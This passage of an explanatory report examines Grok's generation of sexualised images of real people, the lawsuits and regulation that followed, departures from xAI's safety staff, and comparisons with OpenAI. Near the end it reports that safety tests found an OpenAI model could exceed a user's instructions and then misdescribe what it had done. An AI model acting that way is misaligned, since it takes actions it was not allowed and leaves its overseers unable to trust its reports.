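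A law professor told Reuters in February that the Federal Trade Commission could act against xAI for unfair or deceptive practices but that the states were more likely to act. Virginia and Oregon did sue in November. Virginia wants the court to stop the practices, impose civil penalties and order the companies to return money obtained through those practices. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses the company of failing to protect Virginians while "falsely promoting the safety" of X and Grok.

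The states may not have to show that each picture was illegal, because they are suing over deception. They could compare what the companies told users about safety, most obviously in the January announcement, with what Grok did. The companies have a reasonable defence of that announcement, because it covered only the Grok account on X and Grok's public posts did improve. But a user who read that xAI had stopped Grok from undressing people might not have realised that the app would still do it.

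Minnesota took a more direct approach. Its law applies when a company's AI tool lets people alter images of real people to expose intimate body parts, and a court can fine the company as much as $500,000 every time someone unlawfully accesses, downloads or uses the tool. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in July, arguing that the law was overbroad and could punish companies over harmless images even though Grok's rules already ban sexualised images of real people. The objection has some merit, because no filter catches everything and a few mistakes could be extremely expensive. But a ban in Grok's rules does little for the people in the photographs if the tool still lets users make the images.

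On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeded. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, granted xAI an injunction that lasts until the court decides the company's appeal. The injunction does not settle whether the law is valid.

The table lists the main lawsuits by private individuals. Gantert describes the class action, InternetUA gives the date of St. Clair's suit, and Riverfront Times is the only source here for Jess Asato's claim and the details of St. Clair's suit. The claims in all of these suits are allegations.

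| Plaintiff | Where and when | Allegation | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shown in Grok images, in a proposed class action | Federal court in California, January 2026 | Grok made sexualised images of them, which appeared on X | In September the judge refused to move the case to Texas or pause it |
| Ashley St. Clair | New York, January 2026 | Grok made deepfakes of her, some from photographs taken when she was 14 | Suit filed |
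| Jess Asato, a British MP | High Court, June 2026 | Grok made non-consensual images of her | Claim filed |

The plaintiffs in the California class action also allege that spicy mode almost always showed a woman naked from the waist up, even when the user had not asked for nudity. If true, this would undermine the company's claim that abusers worked around its safeguards, because these users would not have been trying to evade them. Jess Weatherbed's test in August 2025, in which Grok made topless videos of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity, lends the allegation some support. But she tried the tool soon after launch, and one reporter's experience cannot establish that this almost always happened.

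SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for current legal claims, including some over Grok, according to InternetUA. Clubic's summary overstates Grok's share by attributing the whole sum to it, since SpaceX also runs X and a rocket business and faces other disputes. Grok's share could be anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the reserve. SpaceX set the money aside before the Minnesota case and the two state suits began. If Minnesota's law took effect and a court imposed the maximum penalty each time, 1,060 violations would cost as much as the entire reserve.

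### Which pressure worked fastest?

Pressure had its fastest effect on Grok's public account on X, where a much lower share of sexualised images was first measured 11 days after the French complaint. xAI introduced the paywall seven days after the complaint and four days after Ofcom's first contact. The paywall coincided with Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that the regulator influenced the date. The timing isn't proof, because the governments' complaints, the press coverage and the public outrage came at the same time.

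Regulators achieved these changes by threatening X, months before they could have proved a case against it. The Ofcom and Commission investigations were both still unfinished nearly 11 months later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without such investigations. Their bans hurt xAI immediately, though the company may have worried less about losing those markets than about larger ones following. VnExpress reports that the Philippines also blocked Grok for a time. In the United States, Grok kept operating with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (19 January 2026).

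It was also easiest to pressure xAI over Grok's public account. Researchers could count its images, victims could see them, and regulators had clear legal authority over X, none of which applied to private images on the app and website. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures made with Grok Imagine that seemed to show minors, and reported them to French regulators. In the last week of January Reuters still got sexualised pictures for two-thirds of its requests.

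Apple had more direct power over the app than most governments, because it controls what people can install on an iPhone. According to VnExpress' account of NBC's reporting, Apple considered removing X from its App Store, then asked the developers of X and Grok for a plan to improve moderation. xAI submitted Grok's code, and Apple eventually approved the latest version. In a letter to US senators on 30 January, Apple said the developer's changes had brought substantial improvement.

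Apple's threat could have produced the fastest improvement in the private tools, but the evidence is mixed. Grok complied less often in Reuters' second round of tests than in the first, but the difference could be chance, and Reuters ran that round two or three days before Apple's letter. Apple's standard for approval was evidently lower than the one ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama met in the same tests. The approved version may also have reached users only after Reuters had finished testing.

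xAI's most drastic response was to the Minnesota law. It said in its complaint that it would disable Grok's image-editing feature for users in the state, even for innocent edits. None of the January measures went that far on the app or website. Because the law penalized every unlawful use, xAI would have had reason to switch off a feature whose filters it could not fully trust. The October injunction has suspended that pressure while the appeal continues.

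## Who left the safety teams, and what is known of their reasons?

Devin Kim appears to be the only named member of xAI's safety staff who has publicly blamed a dispute over safety for his exit. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, three months before it opened image editing to every X account. The dispute he describes was mainly about racial bias and weapons. Three senior safety leaders announced in December 2025 that they were leaving, but reporters have not quoted any of them blaming Grok's images.

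The table lists the main exits from xAI and X, several of which involved people who did not work on safety.

| Date | Who | Work | Kind of exit | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder | Announced he was leaving | To work on safe AI |
| September 2025 | Devin Kim | AI safety | Dismissed | Retaliation, he alleges |
| November 2025 | Half of an X engineering team | Partly trust and safety | Laid off | None reported |
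| December 2025 | Vincent Stark, Norman Mu, Alex Chen | Product safety, AI safety, model behaviour | Announced they were leaving | None reported |
| February 2026 | Jimmy Ba | Co-founder, research and safety | Announced he was leaving | To rethink "the big picture" |
| March 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Co-founder, image generation | Announced he was leaving | None reported |
| November 2026 | About 60 people | Grok Imagine product | Laid off | None reported |

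People who announce that they are leaving have not necessarily resigned. A company can push someone out and still let them word the announcement.

### The dismissal of Devin Kim

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He began leading its research tools that December and moved full-time to the AI safety team in July 2025. His account comes from *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp* (2026), the complaint that his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California court on 9 June 2026.

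Kim says he began pressing for more work on safety in December 2024, after xAI released an image model. He told Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had just become his manager, and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that AI safety had too few resources and too little support. In January and July 2025 he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed stronger tests for biological risk and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions.

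Kim and Hendrycks also studied Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. When Grok praised Hitler on X in July, Kim blamed clumsy instructions that xAI had written to counter a supposed bias in the model. In August he sent xAI's legal department a report on racial discrimination by Grok.

On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on this work and planned to present it to xAI's leaders the following week. But on Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again later that night and told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason.

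The timing is suspicious, but a manager who honestly thought the project was failing might also want to stop it before the presentation. The shifting reasons would be better evidence of retaliation. Hendrycks could confirm or deny that part of the story under oath, whereas much of what Kim says about Ba rests on private conversations between the two.

The warnings Kim describes barely mention sexual images. His complaint doesn't mention spicy mode, which xAI had launched six weeks before his dismissal. His lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" in light of the undressing scandal, but a warning about biological weapons is not evidence that he foresaw fake bikini pictures. His December 2024 complaint about a lack of resources is more relevant, because a company that neglects safety work is more likely to miss problems of every kind. But he did not object then to anything the image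 model had produced.

Kim's main claim is that xAI broke California's whistleblower law. He argues that he had reasonable cause to believe the company was acting illegally, so a court could rule for him without deciding how dangerous Grok was. If the court accepts that Ba had an ordinary reason to dismiss him, he could lose even if his warnings were right. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting (becoming his to keep). If that is true, money may have been part of the motive.

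xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. No court had tested the claims when the suit became public, as eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) pointed out. Ba is not a defendant, so he does not have to file an answer.

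Kim filed his lawsuit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, which brought the case more attention and may have pressured the company to settle. He had also just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. His new job gives him a stake in the subject, but he was working on safety long before he had any reason to sue.

### Did Ba disregard Musk's orders?

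Kim's complaint alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored these directives. This complicates the account in which Musk removed safeguards over his staff's objections. According to Kim, Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway", so he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ba as the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety efforts; if both accounts are right, the person leading xAI's safety work dismissed its value.

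Kim's most concrete example concerns Grok Code 1, a coding model. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid tests that EU rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Kim also says Musk told him in September that Ba could not name a single rubric, or set of scoring criteria, that xAI used to evaluate its models.

This does not necessarily contradict the anonymous source who told Gold that Musk was unhappy about the limits on Imagine, because someone can support safeguards against biological weapons without supporting a filter for bikini edits. Musk could have wanted proper tests for dangerous capabilities while regarding limits on legal sexual images as censorship. His statement in January 2026 that Grok's operating principle was to obey local laws is consistent with holding both views.

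Kim's complaint is also less flattering to Musk in places. Kim says Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything Musk perceived as "woke", and he mentions this goal when explaining the instructions that preceded Grok's praise of Hitler. On the night of his dismissal, Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back, and Musk did not respond. Musk may never have read the message, but he had discussed the project with Kim only three days earlier.

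The directives should also be treated with caution, because Kim doesn't quote them or say when Musk gave them. Kim benefits from presenting himself as someone who followed the owner's wishes, since that makes Ba's decision look like a manager's defiance rather than company policy. Emails or messages from Musk to Ba would be much better evidence than either man's recollection.

### The exits at the end of 2025

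In November 2025, X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a report by The Information that Gold cites. The engineers' departure was involuntary, so it is not evidence that they objected to Grok. The layoffs may still have weakened X's ability to deal with abusive images the following month. It is unclear how large the team was or how much of its time went to safety, so the effect could have been small or serious.

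Three leaders announced their departures in December: Stark, the head of product safety; Mu, who led the safety team for post-training (the later stages of training) and reasoning; and Chen, who led the post-training work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Gold dates their announcements to around the time of Musk's meeting about Imagine. The timing suggests a possible link, but does not establish that they left because of the meeting.

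Neither Gold nor Siddiqui and colleagues report that any of them said so. *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*, a blog post by Moth, quotes a passage from Mu's farewell post. Mu called it "my great privilege to lead the safety team" and listed xAI's first official risk management framework, model cards and rounds of safety training. Model cards are public summaries of a model's abilities, tests and risks. The passage expresses pride in this work and no complaint about xAI.

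Moth is not a very reliable source. The blog post places Mu's farewell in the same week as the co-founders' exits in February 2026, but Gold had already reported the farewell in January. The quotation could still be accurate.

A friendly farewell is also poor evidence of why someone left. On 3 October 2025 Kim posted that "September was my last month at xAI!" and described building some of the world's best systems to speed up Grok's development, as LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* shows. He later alleged that Ba had fired him and that a human resources employee had escorted him from the building, neither of which those opening lines suggested. Some of the people who left in December may have been equally discreet, and others may have found better jobs.

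An anonymous former employee told Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that Grok's turn towards sexual content was due partly to xAI letting its safety team go. "Let go" normally means that the employer made the decision, but he did not name anyone. He may have meant Kim, who was dismissed, or some or all of the December leavers. It is therefore uncertain whether Stark, Mu and Chen resigned and, if they did, whether they would have preferred to stay.

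If the three did object to something at xAI, it may not have been the image tools. Chen's work covered Grok's personality, so a disagreement over the sexualised companions is just as plausible. Mu's team worked on model safety, which includes many risks unrelated to images.

### How small was the safety team?

Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Work on abusive images also involved Stark, Chen and X's own safety staff.

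Some accounts do not distinguish between these jobs. Gold describes all three people who left in December as members of xAI's "already small safety team", and Moth treats their exit as the end of the company's safety oversight. A reader who combines these accounts with the Post's figure might conclude that two or three people were responsible for preventing misuse of Grok's image editor, and that all of them left.

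xAI also advertised for a manager to lead its Safety Operations analysts, who train Grok to enforce the terms of service. The successful applicant's team would also monitor and act on content that broke those terms. The advertisement, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, lists "minimizing existential risks" alongside preventing illegal and harmful content, so xAI itself did not always keep the different kinds of safety work apart. It does not give the number of analysts.

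Kim claims that "most of the safety team left" after his dismissal. He names himself and Alex Pan as members of the AI safety team. If Mu led that same team, the three of them already match the Post's upper figure, and "most of the safety team" could mean just two people.

Even so, xAI had very few people working on severe risks. It reportedly had 1,200 employees in March 2025, according to Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, so three people would have been 0.25% of its workforce. Their share of the technical staff was probably higher, because xAI also employed hundreds of AI tutors. But if one person left a team of three, the other two could not easily test every new model while also handling complaints and writing policy.

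Staffing for work on image abuse is harder to judge because there is no equivalent figure. After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people for the AI safety team and advertised other safety jobs, including one building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety, and another managing responses to law enforcement. The advertisements suggest that xAI thought it had too few safety staff, though a company might also advertise such jobs to reassure regulators.

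### The departures of February 2026

Ba and Tony Wu, the co-founder who led xAI's reasoning team, announced their departures within a day of each other in February 2026. With their departures, six of the twelve founders had left. At least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks, according to Nolan, who wrote that the exact reasons were unclear.

Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team as a friend. According to The Decoder (2026), he wrote that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably go live within a year, and that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". In machine learning, a gradient is used to work out which way to adjust a model; the phrase gives no specific reason for leaving. According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, Ba now works at the University of Toronto, where he was previously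 an assistant professor. His farewell does not mention safety or sexual images.

Musk said that a reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He wanted to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. Some of the exits were therefore his decision, but he did not say which.

The former employee who spoke to Field about the safety team gave a different explanation, saying that many people at xAI were disillusioned by its focus on sexual Grok content and its disregard for safety. This is the most direct evidence that the content itself drove people away, but it is one person's account of his colleagues' motives. He also felt that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" behind its rivals.

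Others gave reasons unrelated to safety. Vahid Kazemi, another former employee, wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was "boring", so he was starting something new. SpaceX's purchase of xAI that month may also have made leaving easier, because xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in SpaceX shares and some could now fund their own companies. The purchase probably does not explain the December exits, which came about two months earlier.

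Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in August 2025 and started an investment firm focused on AI safety. He said he wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity" (SiliconANGLE, *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company*, 2025). He spoke warmly of founding xAI with Musk, who thanked him in return. He may have been disappointed in xAI, but his interest in safety does not prove it.

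Robert Keele, xAI's general counsel until 2025, was more candid. A professor at Columbia Business School told Fortune (2025) that Keele cited differences in worldview with Musk as well as family priorities. Keele was a lawyer, not a member of the safety team, and "worldview" could refer to Musk's politics or management as easily as to Grok. Still, his post shows that a senior employee could leave xAI and publicly say they disagreed with its owner.

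### "Everyone's job is safety"

The former employee who described the safety team's removal told Field that "safety is a dead org at xAI". He said little or no safety review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like CSAM. Another former employee claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", including in the image model. He said engineers released changes immediately and that for a long time no person reviewed them. He also claimed Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship.

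Field's two sources agree on the company's priorities but not on how much protection was left. "Zero safety" cannot be literally true if filters for CSAM were still running, and xAI had blocked some edits of real people on X in January. The claim that staff no longer reviewed releases is more useful because it describes a specific process that a court or regulator could check. Other outlets soon repeated these statements, as Tangermann did in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, but all of these reports rely on the same two people.

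Musk had published an organisation chart with four areas: Grok's main model and voice, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard, a project meant to emulate entire companies with software. It included no safety team. This does not prove that no safety staff remained, because a chart arranged by product could leave out those who work within each area.

Musk replied to the criticism that "everyone's job is safety" and that it was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders", as Moth quotes him. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams but made the safest cars and rockets. CryptoRank paraphrases him more mildly, as saying only that the two companies lack a massive, independent safety department.

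Musk has a point about departments without power. X's safety staff warned about the abuse of Grok's image tools but did not control the tools. A safety team that can only give warnings may reassure the public without protecting anyone. But that is a reason to let the team delay releases, since removing it leaves nobody responsible for safety.

His comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. A crash usually harms Tesla's customers and an explosion destroys SpaceX's own rocket, so both companies suffer quickly from their mistakes. The people Grok undresses are often not xAI customers, so ordinary engineers will feel less pressure to prevent this harm unless someone has the job of representing the people in the photographs.

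A company that makes safe products can still harm people in other ways. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries at SpaceX, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training. The injuries undercut the idea that making safety everybody's job protects everybody, though they are not evidence about the reliability of the company's rockets.

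Musk's approach also requires staff to feel able to object. Field's sources said that many release decisions were made in a group chat that included Musk, and that "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If that is accurate, an engineer who noticed a problem with Imagine would have had to challenge the owner in front of the whole company. The Post reported in the same month as Musk's reply that xAI was recruiting for its AI safety team, so the company's hiring did not entirely match his view of such departments.

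### Exits from the image teams

Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw xAI's image generation product, announced in March 2026 that he had left. Kim had consulted him, among others, about safety before joining xAI, and later shared his own findings on discrimination with him. On the day of Zhang's announcement, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Musk's remark concerned the whole company and does not establish whether Zhang resigned or why.

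All eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left by the end of March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since SpaceX bought xAI, and that Meta and the AI company Thinking Machines had hired some of them. It is hard to single out safety staff because people were leaving almost every part of xAI.

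The company laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine in about a week in November 2026, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They made up most of the team behind the image and video generator. They were product staff, so their exit should not count as a loss of safety staff. Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits the same month, but that does not mean the two events were connected.

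The layoffs could still affect Imagine's guardrails if some of the 60 maintained its filters. SpaceXSI says it continually adjusts its screening. That work requires engineers who know the system, and it is unclear how many of them still have their jobs.

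## Do safety departures affect what a company releases?

Losing safety staff can lead a company to release riskier products, but events at xAI and OpenAI don't follow the same pattern. xAI loosened Grok's limits on sexual images months before three of its senior safety leaders announced they were leaving. OpenAI dismissed an executive who opposed sexual content in ChatGPT, then abandoned the feature less than three months later. Departures can affect releases or result from them in several ways, each implying a different order of events.

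### Five possible links

When safety staff leave, a company has fewer people to test its products and respond to abuse. It may also lose someone with the power to block a launch. A departure can also make a company more careful if the person who leaves warns regulators, investors or the public. Sometimes the release decision comes first and someone leaves in protest. The departure and the release may also have a common cause, such as an owner's priorities or a merger.

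| Link | Expected order | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity | Exit, then weaker releases and slower fixes over the following months | More faults of every kind, with no change in the rules |
| Lost veto | Exit, then soon afterwards a launch that the person had held up | A particular rule or delay that ends after the exit |
| Warning | Public statement, then a delay or tighter limits | Regulators or investors who cite the statement |
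| Protest | Release decision, then exit | A record of the person's objections |
| Common cause | Either order | Exits outside the safety staff, and looser rules in other products |

Dates can rule out some of these links but rarely establish one. If a company has a notable launch every three months, about one exit in three would fall within a month before a launch even if exits and launches were unrelated.

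Launch dates can also mislead, because staff usually hear about a plan before the public does. Someone who quits in protest over a planned product may be gone weeks before it launches. To an outsider, this looks the same as a launch that went ahead because the person blocking it had left. Telling the two cases apart requires the date of the internal decision, which companies seldom publish.

### Which links fit xAI?

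xAI had relaxed its labelling rules by summer 2025 and launched spicy mode in August. Stark, Mu and Chen announced their exits in early December, so their leaving cannot have caused either change. Kim's dismissal in September also came too late.

The timing allows a link between the departures and the opening of image editing to every X account, which also happened in December. Gold's source said Musk was unhappy about restrictions on Imagine around the time the three announced they were leaving, so somebody at xAI was evidently still maintaining some limits. If that person was one of the three, their exit may have removed an obstacle. However, no report identifies a limit that disappeared after they left. The anonymous estimate of Grok's compliance with undressing requests in the spring also suggests that few effective limits on such edits remained.

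xAI's safety staff probably had no veto that their departure could remove. Kim's complaint, filed by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that Ba resisted guardrails for the Grok 4 model in July 2025, against the advice of Kim and others. xAI released the model on 9 July, a day after Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Kim also says Ba indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. If these allegations are true, safety staff could object to a launch but not stop it. Musk is the only person Kim describes as intervening against Ba, in the dispute over legally required tests for Grok Code 1.

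Lost capacity more plausibly explains xAI's response in January 2026. On New Year's Day, an X user complained that Grok's bikini edits had no proper protection for children, and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails. xAI imposed its first restriction eight days later. CCDH's estimates work out to about 273,000 sexualised images a day during the surge, including about 2,100 that appeared to show children, so the three leaders' absence mattered a great deal if they could have brought the restrictions forward by even one day.

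But there is reason to doubt that a staff shortage caused the delay. A paywall requires little safety expertise, so xAI could probably have introduced one sooner if its leaders had wanted to. X users complained in June 2025 that Grok was undressing women, and Grok kept doing it before any of the three had left. In mid-January X and xAI promised to block such edits only where they were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make them in the Grok app. The wording of the promise allowed this, so more engineers would not have prevented it.

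The employees who left in December may have done so in protest, but none has publicly linked their exit to Grok's images. The former employee who told Field that colleagues were disillusioned by sexual content did not name those colleagues.

A common cause of the looser guardrails and the departures fits the evidence best. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, a social network that had long allowed pornography. Musk wanted longer conversations and fewer limits, which could explain the looser labelling, the sexualised companions, his dislike of the limits on Imagine and some of the exits. These priorities would also explain why people left many other parts of the company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, too late to have caused the changes to Grok in 2025, although staff may have anticipated the purchase.

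A common cause of the departures and the looser guardrails is also the easiest of the five links to claim, because it fits any order of events. It needs evidence other than dates, and here that evidence comes largely from anonymous former staff.

Competition may have had a similar effect across the industry. David Evan Harris, who left a responsible-AI job at Meta in 2023 and now teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told Siddiqui and colleagues that guardrails on realistic images of real people were coming down. He thought AI companies were trying to show that they were gaining users and that people might pay for their products. This would help explain why OpenAI, with a much larger safety staff than xAI, also loosened its image rules in 2025.

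### OpenAI's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The plan covered only text, so users could have had sexual conversations but not made explicit images, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Altman also said that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography", Thubron reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. The episode therefore helps in studying how a company handles objections, but it does not bear on OpenAI's image filters.

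Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. Thubron and Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, both rely on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, so their agreement does not confirm either side's account.

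OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In early March the company postponed it again to work on higher priorities, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and personal (Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users*, 2026). Later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date.

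OpenAI held off on the launch after dismissing Beiermeister, which suggests that she had not been blocking it. She probably had no veto, because Altman announced the feature publicly and work on it continued despite her opposition.

OpenAI said it stopped because it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Reports described more specific problems. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and reliably reversing that training was harder than they expected. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. xAI took a similar risk when it let its staff label sexual material, and it had far fewer people to look for side effects.

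The check on users' ages was also unreliable. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, while Engadget reports that the system at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults. The second figure is more relevant, because an adult mistaken for a child only loses access to erotica. Engadget also reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. If all of them were under 18, the system would have classified 12 million as adults. Some teenagers are 18 or 19, and many would not have looked for erotica, but the number exposed could still have been in the millions.

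OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside experts, unanimously warned that users of the planned erotic chatbot might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in. OpenAI continued anyway. Some employees questioned whether the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive in OpenAI's later decision to shelve the feature. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI was dropping projects it considered peripheral, and the company announced the end of Sora in the same week.

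The Grok scandal probably strengthened the investors' case. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* links their concern to the threats of legal action and national bans that xAI faced after the undressing images. If he is right, xAI's failure did more to stop adult mode than any departure from OpenAI. News of Beiermeister's dismissal may have contributed by making a private disagreement public, but there is no report that investors acted because of it.

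The decision to build adult mode apparently led to at least one departure. A former senior employee reportedly gave it as a main reason for leaving and said that AI should not replace friends or family. Because adult mode never launched, comparing departures only with launch dates would miss this case.

Outsiders had about five months to raise concerns between Altman's announcement and the decision to shelve the feature. One warning was *Moral hazard*, a DT Next article that appears to be a reprint of an essay by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. It argues that OpenAI's promises about users' mental health matter less than whether its fixes work. By contrast, reporters were trying Grok's spicy mode within about a week of its announcement, which left too little time for a warning to have much effect.

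### Jan Leike's public resignation

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is the best-known example of a safety leader leaving and saying why. Leike led the superalignment team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023.

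Leike resigned within days of the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, so he was protesting a long series of decisions, not only the new model. OpenAI then dissolved his team.

His warning may have had some effect. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee, with Altman as a member. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, removed Altman from it and gave it the power to delay a launch. The company had other reasons to create the committee, since it was starting to train a new model and faced criticism from many sides, but this sequence is what one would expect if the warning had worked. But OpenAI also lost both of the team's leaders and then the team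 itself.

OpenAI's looser image rules of March 2025 probably had little to do with these exits. Leike's team studied how to control future systems and did not set the rules on drawing celebrities or swastikas. The looser rules also came ten months after the exits.

### A release cancelled after tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model planned for October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. The problem did not concern images, but the case helps test whether departures lead to careless releases.

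OpenAI had recently lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics. The Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* names Chloé Bakalar, who left without a public announcement, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. OpenAI's tests still detected the fault, and its leaders acted on the result. If losing such people had quickly weakened the company's testing, one might have expected it to miss the fault or release the model anyway.

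The departures may still have done harm. Heidecke or his colleagues may have designed the tests that caught the fault, in which case the harm would show only when new models needed new tests. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful, because Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. Releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been awkward so soon afterward.

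Still, the cancellation depended on a process that could continue after individual employees left, in which staff ran the tests and someone with authority accepted the results. X's safety staff, by contrast, struggled even to find the right team at xAI. Keeping safety staff will not change much if their warnings cannot reach anyone with the power to act.

### When leaving has more effect than staying

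In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives voice more time to work.

Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if its leaders mind losing the person. Musk regarded some safety limits as censorship, so he may not have minded much when someone who defended them left. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most determined critics. For example, parents who move their children out of a failing school are often those who would have fought hardest to improve it. At an AI company, each safety-minded person who leaves quietly can make it easier to loosen the guardrails again, because fewer of those who remain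 will object.

Threatening to leave can influence a company more than leaving. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. That dispute was not about image rules. A safety team of two or three people could not exert that much pressure without the support of researchers whom the company could not easily replace.

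Critics who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War and became tolerated as resident doubters. Their objections lost force because everyone knew what they would say. A safety employee who objects to every launch risks the same outcome, particularly if the company can point to that person as proof that it listens to critics.

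Suppose a safety leader expects five risky launches in the next few years and has a 10% chance of stopping each one by arguing from within. If she stayed, she would stop half a launch on average. If she resigned with a friendly farewell, she would stop none. If she resigned and publicly explained why, she might have a 30% chance of stopping the next launch but no influence over the others, for an average of 0.3. Staying would therefore stop more launches on average than resigning publicly, unless her chance of success inside the company fell below 6% per launch.

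The example leaves out that a public resignation may have lasting effects, as Leike's may have had, and that the company may appoint a more compliant successor. It still explains why leaving quietly is usually the least effective choice for someone who wants to change a product. The people who left xAI in December may not have wanted to change the product, or may have been unable to speak freely, so their silence is weak evidence of their views.

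Warnings about an image generator are also most useful before anyone has used it. Kim made his allegations public about nine months after his dismissal, well after the undressing scandal.

### What protects people who speak out?

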